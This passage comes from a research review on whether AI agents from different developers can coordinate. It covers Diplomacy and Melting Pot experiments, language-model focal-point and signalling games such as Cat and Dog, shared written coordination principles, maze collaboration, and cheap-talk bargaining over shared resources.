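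However, both calculations used the same network to predict human play. Two companies would each train their own network, perhaps on games from different groups of people. SearchBot learned from 46,148 games on one website, and its score of 26.6 per cent against people came from 116 games on the same site. Its success shows that it learned that community's habits, which may not be universal. The Indian and American players preferred different divisions of a reward, which suggests that agents trained on data from different groups could disagree as those groups do.

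Diplodocus also did well in a pool that included other researchers' agents, several of which had learned from human games. This is encouraging, but its high score could come from either stronger play or greater compatibility. A better test would pair equally strong agents that separate teams had trained on separate human data. Language models share a much larger body of human text, so they may have more habits in common than these Diplomacy agents.

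### Melting Pot

Diplomacy is one game with one kind of competition, whereas *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced 21 simulated worlds that range from pure competition to common interest. Most are for about eight players. Agents can practise in each world without limit, but never with the "background" players they will meet in the test. The researchers trained these players separately to behave in particular ways.

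The setting is like that of a carmaker that doesn't know how common its cars will be on the road. In "resident" tests, the agents under study outnumber the unfamiliar players, so their way of cooperating has to keep working with a few outsiders present. In "visitor" tests, they are the minority and may have to adapt to the majority's conventions. In another test, every player is a copy of one trained agent, which shows what happens if everyone behaves as it does.

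Leibo and colleagues trained groups of agents with three learning algorithms. They also trained a "prosocial" version of each, whose agents shared their rewards. In an eight-player version of Bach or Stravinsky, the average rewards were:

| Learning algorithm | With training partners | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 10.8 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| A3C, prosocial | 10.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| OPRE | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
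| OPRE, prosocial | 10.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| V-MPO | 7.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 8.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

An agent trained directly on each test earned 14.9 in the first and 6.5 in the second. So there was less to win in the second test, but all the agents could still have done much better.

The researchers attribute the prosocial A3C and OPRE agents' low rewards to exploitation. These agents had practised only with cooperative partners, so they had no defence against selfish ones. On this account, the low rewards came from other players outcompeting them, not from a clash between two cooperative conventions. The explanation is less convincing for Bach or Stravinsky than for a game like Stag Hunt, because an agent that gives way to a stubborn partner in Bach or Stravinsky still earns something. Simple mismatches may also have contributed.

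Other low scores had different causes. In two cooking worlds, no agent did better than random play even with its training partners, so its failure with strangers doesn't show whether conventions matter. In a world where players carry molecules to keep chemical reactions going, OPRE agents earned 237.9 with their training partners and between 138.6 and 177.6 in the four tests with unfamiliar players. With copies of a single agent, the reward fell to 1.5. Leibo and colleagues explain that some agents had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest, so a group of copies had nobody to fill the missing roles.

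### How retaliation could spread

A few Melting Pot tests bear more directly on conflict. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single visitor joins seven players that cooperate at first. If others defect against one of these players twice, or once in a harsher version, it defects against everyone for the rest of the game. Its defections then provoke players that had no part in the original dispute, until all seven are defecting.

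The researchers built this response into the background players, so it isn't evidence that independently trained agents would learn it. It also starts only when the visitor actually defects. But a player that mistook an unfamiliar form of cooperation for defection could set off the same chain reaction. Unlike the data-link agents, which harmed only each other, these players would harm everyone they met.

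In another world, players claim land by painting it and can shoot one another with a beam that removes the target. Eight agents under study share this world with an unfamiliar player that paints as much land as it can but rarely shoots. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the group should often shoot the newcomer early, so that the others can keep dividing the land by the convention they learned in training. The group would then be actively harming another player to defend a convention. However, the suggestion is the designers' view of a good strategy, not a measure of how often agents used it, and the newcomer's behaviour could reasonably be called greedy.

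### What the later contests measured

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the focus on unfamiliar partners, and the suite became the basis for a public competition the following year. According to *Melting Pot Contest*, the competition tested how well agents could adapt their cooperative skills to new partners in mixed-motive games. Twenty-three teams took part, and the organisers tested the final entries in 51 situations the teams had not seen. On average, the entries did better than the best earlier agents.

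High scores did not necessarily mean that an agent coordinated well with strangers. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed which social skills each situation required, such as following conventions, forgiving others and returning favours. Their model predicts an entry's score by multiplying seven numbers, one for each skill. Each number is the entry's chance of success with that skill if the situation requires it, or a separate chance, ρ, if it does not. They estimated both chances for each entry.

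The highest-scoring entries tended to have a high ρ, so they did especially well where these skills mattered little. Some lower-scoring entries seemed better at following conventions and returning favours. The winning team had written its agent's rules by hand for each world. Tešić and colleagues warn that their estimates for some skills are uncertain because those skills appeared in only a few situations. Still, their analysis shows that a ranking by total score can hide the ability the contest was meant to test.

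The organisers announced the successor, the contest in which language-model agents chose pubs and haggled over fruit, in *The Concordia Contest*. Smith and colleagues conclude in their December 2025 report that few entries did well across very different social situations. Those that did better tended to be persuasive, adaptable and good at following norms.

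## Do today's systems from different developers hold incompatible conventions?

Rival companies train their language models on much the same human writing, which includes conventions for labelling diagrams, dividing bills and giving way in corridors. Two models from different companies might therefore follow the same convention the first time they interact.

This would work through focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. People often choose 1, 50 or 100, so they match far more often than the one time in a hundred expected from random choice. Models from different developers could also coordinate this way if the same options stood out to all of them.

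### Do the same options stand out to every model?

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tests this with 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier research on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version of the task, a player scores only by choosing the same option as an unknown partner. The researchers gave the questions to seven open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, shuffled the order of the options, and calculated how often two answers drawn at random would match.

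The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. In one Nottingham question, players chose between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. Most people chose money, so two people would match about 87 per cent of the time. The models' most common answer was chocolate, and two of their answers would match about 54 per cent of the time. Another question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. Choosing the first option works only if both agents see the list in the same order, which software from two different companies may not guarantee.

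The models had the knowledge they needed to agree. When the researchers told them to choose the option most unlike the others, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. When the researchers asked them to choose as someone from Nottingham would, their overall agreement matched or exceeded that of people. Shared background knowledge can therefore help models make the same choice, but these models needed to be told which part of it to use, and two developers would have to give their models the same instruction.

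The pooled answers include pairs from the same developer, so they overstate agreement between developers. Agreement rose when the researchers looked at one family of models at a time, so each family seems to have some distinct preferences. In the same study's bargaining game, a model did about as well as a cooperative player, but its partners were people, so the game didn't test whether models from different developers have compatible conventions.

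### A light that means "cat" or "dog"

Hayler and colleagues tested models from different developers more directly with a version of the cat-dog game in which Bob's guess again wins or loses 10 points. Alice now removes a wall to show Bob the pet, and the 5-point penalty for this leaves the pair with 5 points. Bob gets only half a point for ending the game.

If Alice believes that Bob shares her code for the light with probability p, and expects him to guess, a signal is worth

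10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

If there is no reason to expect one code over the other, p is ½ and the signal is worth 0. Alice should use the light only if p is above ¾, and otherwise remove the wall. Bob should end the game if he sees a signal he can't interpret, because ending it earns him half a point and a blind guess earns 0 on average.

The models had no special training for the game. They read the rules, an explanation of how the researchers would pair them with other agents, and an instruction to aim for a high score in those pairings. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini acknowledged in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better and that it could not be sure of Bob's choice. It also noted that removing the wall guaranteed 5 points, but it chose to try for 10. It used "light on" to mean "cat" because it reasoned that an action usually goes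 with the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light was naturally a warning and so meant "dog". It guessed dog without considering the option to end the game, and the pair lost 10 points.

Either explanation would sound reasonable by itself. Human writing contains many examples of warning lights and many lists in which "on" goes with the first item, so training on similar text left the two models with more than one natural code.

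A single exchange doesn't show whether a model follows the same code every time. To find out, Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs for the game, each of which could play both roles. They paired each program with itself, with another program that the same model had written separately, and with programs by other models. The average scores were:

| Model | One program in both roles | Two programs by this model | With other models' programs |
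|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each seemed to have its own convention. Programs by the same model gave the light the same meaning, but they did badly with programs by other models. The remaining three models had no stable code. Two programs by Claude Opus 4.5 usually gave the light opposite meanings, so it would be misleading to say Claude's convention clashed with another model's. The middle column is only a rough guide because it comes from three pairs of programs for each model.

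Across all pairs of different models, the average was −0.51, close to the 0 expected if each program chose its code at random. Shared training text gave the models no visible advantage in this game. Many programs matched the first pet with the first signal, so "on" meant "cat". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant "cat".

### Nine games with different results

Cat and Dog was one of nine games in the study. Two others repeat a similar signalling problem for ten rounds, using levers instead of pets. In the harder of the two, neither player knows which button produces which signal. In Brittle Bridge, two agents cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, for a loss of 1,000 points. In Narrow Tunnel, two agents must swap ends of a tunnel, part of which has room for only one of them. In the remaining games, players signal which card they hold, choose a row and column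 from a grid, or try to pull the same lever when each sees the levers in a different order.

These are the average scores of the programs by the same five models:

| Game | One program in both roles | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ten rounds of signalling | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Ten rounds, unknown buttons | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
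| Tiny Hanabi, one best code | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equal codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Brittle Bridge | −185 | −86 | −147 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| Grid choice | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Shuffled levers | 4.58 | 6.10 | 5.49 |

Pairing different models lowered scores most in the first two games. In ten rounds of signalling, players who revealed the answer every time would score 50. Pairs of programs written by different models averaged about half that, even though the rounds were repeated to let players develop a code.

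In several other games, two programs written by the same model did no better than programs written by different models. Each program made arbitrary choices, and using the same model did little to align them. The Brittle Bridge scores are poor even when one program controls both agents, so many of those failures came from bad planning rather than incompatible conventions.

The two versions of Tiny Hanabi show how shared conventions can help or hurt. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. The second player sees that move before choosing their own. Playing B is safe and scores 8 if the second player responds sensibly. A pair can score 10 if the first player uses A and C to reveal which card they hold.

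In the version with two equal codes, A could stand for either card. Most programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, following alphabetical and numerical order. As a result, programs by different models averaged 9.53 together, above the safe score of 8 that the usual zero-shot methods would produce. In the original version, only the reverse code is sure to score 10. Some programs used that code and others kept to alphabetical order, which reduced the average between different models to 6.48.

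Another game offered a choice between a lever worth 1.01 points and a lever marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-scoring lever, while programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Each model would do well with a copy of itself but fail with the other. This is a clearer example of incompatible conventions than Claude's play in Cat and Dog, because each model chose consistently.

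Models from different developers did much better in a hinting game. Each player held several cards with two features, such as a colour and a shape. One player showed one of their own cards to indicate a target in the partner's hand. Sometimes no card matched the target, so the partner had to work by elimination. When researchers paired models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the models did about as well as people and used similar reasoning. A common background helped here because the cards gave clues to the right answer.

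In a small version of Hanabi, however, that background included a convention that only some players assume. Experienced human players often follow the Good Touch Principle, giving hints only about cards that will eventually be playable. In a common failure, the player who received a hint assumed that the partner was following this principle when the partner was not.

### The effect of different words

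Changing the labels in a game should make little difference to a model that understands the coordination problem. Hayler and colleagues tested this in the game Cat and Dog by changing "light on" and "light off" to red and blue lights. Although the rules and payoffs stayed the same, GPT models removed the wall more often. Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, removed it less often and ended the game more often.

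A German translation of the rules strengthened the change in Qwen3-14B. Translation can also reverse a code based on alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Two agents using the same rule could therefore disagree if they read the game in different languages. This difference is realistic for agents that work on the same website in different countries.

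The researchers also told each model that its partner was an identical copy. A model with a stable idea of the natural code could now have used the light safely and scored 10, but performance fell. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent. In the rest, it switched the light on regardless of which pet it saw, which gave Bob no information. The model seemed to assume that a copy would understand it, although it had no consistent code to share.

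Copies of a model have an easier task when both must choose the same option. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* also had 13 models play with copies of themselves, and scored them from −1 for the worst total payoff to 1 for the best, with 0 for the weakest equilibrium that treats the players alike. In one example with the contract game's payoffs, both copies chose contract A and earned 3 and 2 points. They would average 1.2 each in the equilibrium where both randomize their choices.

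Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best total in five of the seven types of two-player game. Scores were much lower when copies of a model had to take different roles. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in a game that rewarded them for choosing different options. In Bach or Stravinsky, a small version of Google's Gemma 4 scored −0.88, though GPT-5.6 Luna scored above the baseline. None of these games paired different models, so good scores don't show that agents from rival developers would coordinate.

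### Do newer models agree more often?

Greater general ability did not reliably help in Cat and Dog. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall when playing Alice and ended the game when they saw an unexplained signal while playing Bob. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, always switched the light on when playing Alice, regardless of the pet.

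More reasoning sometimes made matters worse. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points with low reasoning effort and 0.86 with high effort, since longer reasoning more often ended in the assumption that the partner shared its code. Grok 4.1 Fast also did slightly worse on average, but its scores varied too much to show a clear trend. Among newer models, higher effort made Alice more likely to remove the wall:

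| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Claude Opus 5 improved greatly, but GPT-5.6 Sol still removed the wall much less often than the older GPT-5.2. Google's models changed in the opposite direction from the GPT models. Gemini 3 Pro consistently relied on the light, while the later Gemini 3.1 Pro presumably always removed the wall when it played Alice, since it scored exactly 5 with every partner in that role.

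A new release can change how a company's agents coordinate, even if the company didn't intend it to. Partners that got used to the previous release may have to adjust again. Results from a few models in 2026 may also be weak evidence about their successors, so developers would need to repeat such tests after each major update.

### Written principles that developers could share

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text about coordination and put it in their agents' prompts. The text serves the same purpose as other-play, but through prompting instead of training. It is an instruction to avoid any signalling code that an equivalent code could replace, and any division of roles that the players could equally well reverse, without reference to the details of any particular game.

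The researchers tested these principles in Cat and Dog with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2. Each model played five games in each role with every other model. Pairs of different models averaged about 2.9 points without the principles, and every pair scored 5 in every game with them. Giving the models examples of successful play from other games instead worked less reliably.

The same text also made some agents too cautious. These results come from Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, which played with copies of themselves. A game counts as a failure if its score is at or below a threshold that the researchers set for that game:

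| Game | Model | Average score: without, then with principles | Failure rate: without, then with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75, 5.00 | 53%, 0% |
| Cat and Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50, 5.00 | 9%, 0% |
| Ten rounds of signalling | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8, 50.0 | 4%, 0% |
| Ten rounds of signalling | GPT-5.2 | 82.7, 50.0 | 16%, 0% |
| Brittle Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −150, −16 | 14%, 30% |
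| Brittle Bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.0, −13.7 | 10%, 10% |

In the ten-round game, the agents paid to reveal the answer every time and never built a code, which would have earned them much more. On the bridge, each agent sometimes waited for the other to go first. Grok's average still improved, probably because a long wait hurts the average much less than a collapse. A developer who cares most about avoiding disasters might accept that trade-off, while one who cares about completed crossings might not.

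The principles helped less when models wrote programs. In Cat and Dog, the average score between different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, but in Tiny Hanabi with two equal codes, it fell from 9.53 to 7.10. The models already shared a convention that worked well, alphabetical order, but the principles discouraged it because it is arbitrary.

The researchers then used language models to search for a better text. GPT-5.4 helped generate and refine candidates, and the search kept those that improved coordination between separately written programs in Cat and Dog and in Brittle Bridge. The resulting text tells an agent to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations by its partner. It was about two-thirds shorter than the first version and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast. Gains in coordination between different models were modest, and neither version raised scores in small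 Hanabi.

Some of the benefit remains even if only one developer adopts the principles. If Alice removes the wall, any competent Bob can guess correctly, whatever code he would otherwise have used. In the lever game, by contrast, an agent trained by other-play scored nothing with a self-play partner. The contract game has no such safe option, so advice to avoid arbitrary choices would not help the agents choose which contract to sign.

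Because all nine games are common-interest games, the experiments can reveal misunderstandings but not a tendency to retaliate.

### Mixed pairs in a maze

Agents that can talk to each other can still disagree about what their words refer to, so conversation may not remove the need for a prior convention. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each saw a different half of the squares. They could talk freely but had to agree on every move. A third model extracted their route from the conversation, and the researchers gave partial credit for getting closer to the goal.

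The researchers also gave a single agent both half-maps to distinguish poor collaboration from poor maze-solving. Most models could solve at least part of the maze alone, but nearly all did worse when working with a copy of themselves. The drop was especially large for some smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent named squares by (row, column) and the second by (column, row), and neither said which system it was using. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same squares in both systems, so the agents' first exchange did not reveal the mismatch. Both systems are common in human writing. Even two copies of one model picked different ones, perhaps because each saw a different partial map or because of randomness in their outputs.

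Some models prevented such confusion by defining their terms. In its first message, OpenAI's o3 described its coordinate system, stated the starting position and asked for the missing information. GPT-4.1 mini explained the symbols on its map but not how it would name locations. Across a larger sample of conversations, pairs that established more common ground tended to do better, even after the researchers controlled for model family and route length.

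The researchers then paired models of different strength and from different developers. Results depended heavily on which model spoke first, possibly because the first speaker sets the terms for both agents. A weaker model did much better when a stronger one handled the opening messages before the weaker one took over.

This is evidence that communication habits matter, but not that each developer has its own convention, because many models had trouble even with copies of themselves.

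### Training on different national rules

Developers may also give similar models incompatible conventions by training them for different places. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one on American driving rules, which require cars to move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to move left. A separate model described images of traffic in words, and the two driving models chose actions based on those descriptions.

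The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this additional training and in 31 of 40 afterwards. A fairly ordinary step in adapting a model can therefore override the habits it shares with another copy, so two companies that started with the same model could produce incompatible agents.

It doesn't show how often developers do so. The researchers deliberately taught the models opposite rules, then put them in situations where the difference mattered. Both copies also came from one developer and are much older than current models. The results therefore don't estimate failure rates for different companies' models (5 per cent before training) or for cars on the road (77.5 per cent). Real self-driving car companies know which country a car is in and have strong reasons to follow its law. Trouble is more likely to come from local customs on matters the law leaves open, such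 as who reverses when two cars meet on a narrow street.

### Encounters between deployed cars

A 2024 video cited by Hayler and colleagues shows two Waymo cars meeting at a narrow passage, each holding back to let the other through. This caution works well with human drivers, who usually take the opportunity to go first, but when both cars are equally cautious, neither makes progress. Because both cars came from the same company, the deadlock resembles two copies choosing the same role rather than two developers using different conventions.

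The Narrow Tunnel game has the same structure, and its results suggest the problem is solvable. Programs often got stuck, but models that chose one move at a time did much better when playing with copies of themselves. Grok 4.1 Fast never failed in 50 games, and GPT-5.2 failed in 2 per cent. These models could respond to what had just happened, whereas a program could use only the responses its author had planned.

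Robotaxis from different companies have also blocked one another, as in the Austin standoff of October 2026, but nobody has established that incompatible conventions caused that standoff. A perception error is suspected, and the Waymo's decision to keep creeping forward could also have been a planning error that would have caused trouble with any other vehicle.

To attribute such an incident to learned conventions, investigators would need driving logs from both companies showing that each car correctly identified the other and its direction, then followed a habit that normally works within its own fleet. They could also replay the encounter in simulation, pairing each car with another from the same company. If both of those pairs passed without difficulty and only the mixed pair got stuck, incompatible conventions would be the likely cause.

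## Can agents repair a mismatch by talking?

Most of the agents that failed to coordinate in the earlier experiments could not send messages. Language models can talk before they act, which should be enough for them to coordinate when their interests align. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because sending them does not directly affect payoffs or commit the sender to anything.

Suppose one driving agent tells another "I will keep left" before they meet. If the other agent believes this, its best response is to keep left too. The speaker then has good reason to do as it said, because lying would cause a crash that hurts both. The message solves the problem whichever side each agent learned in training, as long as the listener can switch.

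If both agents speak at once, they may announce different sides. If each chooses at random, this happens half the time, but they can try again. The probability that they still disagree after n attempts is (½)ⁿ, which is about 3 per cent after five attempts.

Talking also depends on conventions. According to *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), adding a finite set of free messages to a game has little effect on which outcomes can be equilibria. The old equilibria survive because players can send messages at random and ignore the ones they receive. An agent that learned with such players would ignore a helpful announcement. Language models are less likely to have this problem because they learn from human writing, where messages usually mean something. But they can still use the same words differently, as two copies of Grok 3 did when they named the squares of a maze in opposite orders.

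Davidson and colleagues found that, after allowing for how strong the models were, the odds of a disagreement in those maze conversations were 40 per cent lower between copies of one model than between different models. When copies did disagree, though, they were just as likely as mixed pairs to argue about strategy or terms instead of facts. Some mixed pairs resolved their disagreements. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move, Grok 3 mini noticed the confusion, went over the map again and asked whether they now agreed, and Gemini accepted its mistake.

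In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 32 puzzles in which each of two agents saw only part of the information. In failed conversations, agents tended to make the same four mistakes: they stated things that neither had been told, did not ask for information they lacked, did not combine what each knew, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions aimed at all four mistakes recovered about 38 per cent of the performance that copies of a model lost by working as a pair.

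The same study paired a weak model, GPT-4.1 nano, with stronger ones. GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35 out of 1 with a copy of itself and between 0.71 and 0.76 with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5 was not a visibly better partner than the other two, even though it comes from the same developer as GPT-4.1 nano, but one such pair can't rule out an effect of sharing a developer. A strong partner does not always help, and *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports cases in which a strong and a weak model did worse together than two weak ones.

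### Why a bargaining problem is harder to talk through

In the contract game, the buyer prefers contract A and the supplier prefers contract B. If only the buyer can speak, it can get contract A by announcing "I will name contract A", because the supplier then gets 2 points for naming A too and nothing otherwise. But the supplier would rather make the announcement itself, so if both can speak, each may announce its own favourite and hope the other gives way.

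Suppose each agent sends one message, at the same time as the other, and either insists on its favourite or offers to yield. If exactly one insists, they sign the contract it wants. If both insist or both yield, the messages have settled nothing, and the agents choose as they would have without talking, for an average of 1.2 points each. If the partner insists with probability q, insisting and yielding are equally good when

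1.2q + 3(1 − q) = 2q + 1.2(1 − q),

so q is 9/13, or about 69 per cent. In this equilibrium the agents agree in 70 per cent of meetings, up from 48 per cent without messages, and average 1.75 points. Further rounds of the same kind of talk bring the average closer to 2 points but never above it. That is only what an agent gets by giving way, and it means that the agents still fail to agree in at least one meeting out of five.

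The agents could make better use of their messages by each saying "heads" or "tails" at random, then signing contract A if the words match and contract B if they differ. Neither agent can change the odds by its choice of word, so each expects 2.5 points. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) similarly finds that one simultaneous message of 0 or 1 from each player can be enough for coordination, even when the players privately prefer different options. In both cases, however, the players must already share another convention, for what to do with the messages.

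Talk also lets agents lie. In the asymmetric concert game, another offer worth 1 point raised the row player's payoff under the Nash product by half a point. The row player would gain just as much by inventing such an offer, so its partner has reason to doubt even a real one. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites a general result that when bargainers have private information, no procedure can both make honesty worthwhile and secure every possible gain.

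Experiments with people fit the theory fairly well. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), groups of four played a repeated game. When cooperation was clearly worthwhile in the long run, they almost never cooperated without chat and almost always did with it. Chat did not have this effect when cooperation was barely worthwhile. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages helped language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but that the models coordinated less well with messages in Battle of the Sexes. The Battle of the Sexes result is less certain because the researchers ran fewer of those games.

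Agents can also fail to act on a clear request. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, represent three groups. One representative requested a plan, another chose the single plan to put to a vote, and that plan passed only if all three voted yes. In one game, a failed vote would leave the groups with 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative requested a plan that would give them 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one that gave its own group 77, the second group 33 and the third 71. The second representative voted no, so every group ended up with fewer points than the requested plan would have given it.

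In all 60 games of the final experiment, the representative whose group stood to lose asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but only 6 games ended with such a plan. When the proposer could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 games did. The proposer could see every payoff in both cases, which suggests that many of its failed offers were miscalculations rather than deliberate refusals to compromise. Ali cautions that it may have just picked the plan with the highest number beside it. All three representatives were the same model, so differences between developers played no part in these results.

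### Sharing wood, stone and gold

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, ran the most detailed test so far of whether language models can resolve a conflict of interest by talking. In a four-round game, two agents buy from a shared pool of, for example, 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each has a budget of 18 and three private projects that turn particular mixes of resources into points. The agents can exchange up to five messages each, then decide separately what to buy. If their combined demand for any resource exceeds the supply (an "overdraw"), both get zero for that round. Afterwards, each agent sees what the other bought but not what the other earned.

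In one game, an agent could turn 1 stone and 5 wood into 9 points, while its partner could turn 5 stone and 1 wood into 9 points. With the whole pool to itself, either agent could complete its project twice and earn 18 points. Together, they could earn at most 19. The researchers measure conflict of interest by dividing this joint maximum by the sum of what each agent could earn with the whole pool, which gives 19/36, or about 0.53. They used games with ratios of about 0.5 (strong conflict), 0.8 and 1.0. At 1.0, both agents can get everything they want if they plan well.

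The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in all six pairings, over 720 games and 2,880 rounds. In half the games, one agent forgot everything between rounds. In half the games, the projects changed every round. They kept only problems that every model could solve alone on the first attempt when it had all the information, so poor results suggest a problem with the interaction rather than weak arithmetic.

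Talking made a large difference for pairs of copies, the only pairs the researchers also tested in silence. Under strong conflict, efficiency, the share of the best possible joint reward that a pair earned, rose from 18.0 per cent in silence to 63.2 per cent with talk. Overdraws fell from about 78 to about 31 per cent of rounds. Even with fully compatible goals, efficiency rose from 56.8 to 87.2 per cent, because several good plans existed and the agents had to pick the same one.

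Across all six pairings, 24.7 per cent of rounds under strong conflict still ended in an overdraw, compared with 6.9 per cent when goals were compatible. Pairs usually recovered quickly. They had a positive score in 83.3 per cent of the rounds that followed an overdraw, which is close to the share of all rounds that avoided one. The data-link agents, by contrast, never recovered from their first misunderstanding. The agents that lost their memory could not hold a grudge, which may have helped, but most pairs evidently responded to a lost round by changing their plans rather than retaliating.

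### Did models from different developers do worse?

If each developer's models had their own incompatible way of negotiating, mixed pairs should have done worse than pairs of copies. Under strong conflict, they did not:

| Pair | Overdrawn rounds | Efficiency | Rounds with the best joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with a copy | 22.7% | 68.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a copy | 30.0% | 63.7% | 27.5% |
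| Qwen 3.5 Flash with a copy | 38.8% | 56.8% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 79.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 74.0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 63.8% | 21.9% |

Claude and GPT-5 mini wasted far fewer rounds together than either did with a copy of itself. This is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that agents from different developers will clash whenever their interests conflict.

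Mixed pairs were more efficient because they overdrew less often, not because they made better deals. An overdrawn round scores zero, so a pair's efficiency depends on how often it avoids overdraws and how well it does in the remaining rounds. Dividing efficiency by the share of rounds without an overdraw gives between 88 and 93 per cent for all six pairs. Two of the three mixed pairs reached the best joint result less often than either model did with a copy of itself, although the gap was tiny for GPT-5 mini and Qwen.

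Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help when goals conflict. That is plausible, since two copies of a model may reach for the same resource for the same reason, but they did not test this explanation. When goals conflicted less, stronger models did worse when paired with weaker ones. At the middle level of conflict, GPT-5 mini's efficiency was 85.6 per cent with a copy of itself and 77.4 per cent with Qwen. Two copies of Qwen reached only 61.2 per cent, so Qwen's lower ability explains the drop at least as well as incompatibility does.

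No mixed pair played without talking, so the experiment can't show how badly the habits of different developers' models clashed, or how much of the clash talking repaired. The models had also learned from much the same human text, and every agent was told to maximise its own reward. No developer had trained its model to defend a particular idea of fairness, which is what caused trouble in the concert game. Efficiency was measured by adding the two rewards together, so a pair could score well because one model regularly gave way to the other. The comparison rests on 40 games for each pairing at each level of conflict, and none of the three models was its developer's most capable.

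### Forgetting, cheating or disagreeing about fairness?

Yao and colleagues describe four ways in which the conversations failed. Only one has much to do with norms.

Some pairs lacked a shared history because one partner's memory of earlier rounds had been wiped. By the fourth round of one game, the agents had divided the resources, with one taking the glass and the other the ruby. An agent with no memory of earlier rounds would have had to negotiate that division again. When one partner's memory was wiped, the share of rounds with the best joint result fell by 7.7 percentage points for copies of Qwen and 6.3 for copies of GPT-5 mini. It rose slightly for copies of Claude, which usually kept talking until they ran out of messages.

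Memory could also keep agents in a bad plan. When two copies of Qwen had compatible goals but had settled on a poor division, they repeated it unchanged in 31 of 51 cases, compared with only 5 of 24 when one of them had forgotten the earlier rounds. Many agents also accepted the first proposal they heard, often before either side had explained what it needed. Claude accepted 44 per cent of explicit proposals, Qwen 32 per cent and GPT-5 mini 21 per cent.

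Equal division caused a different problem. In one game both agents wanted 6 of the 10 units of stone. One explained that with 6 it could run a project twice and earn 18 points, but they agreed on 5 each as a "middle ground", which left enough stone for only one run. The two agents shared a norm of fairness, but they lost points because they applied it to quantities of stone without considering what the stone was worth to each of them. Agents asked for equal amounts in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and about half of these had a poor outcome.

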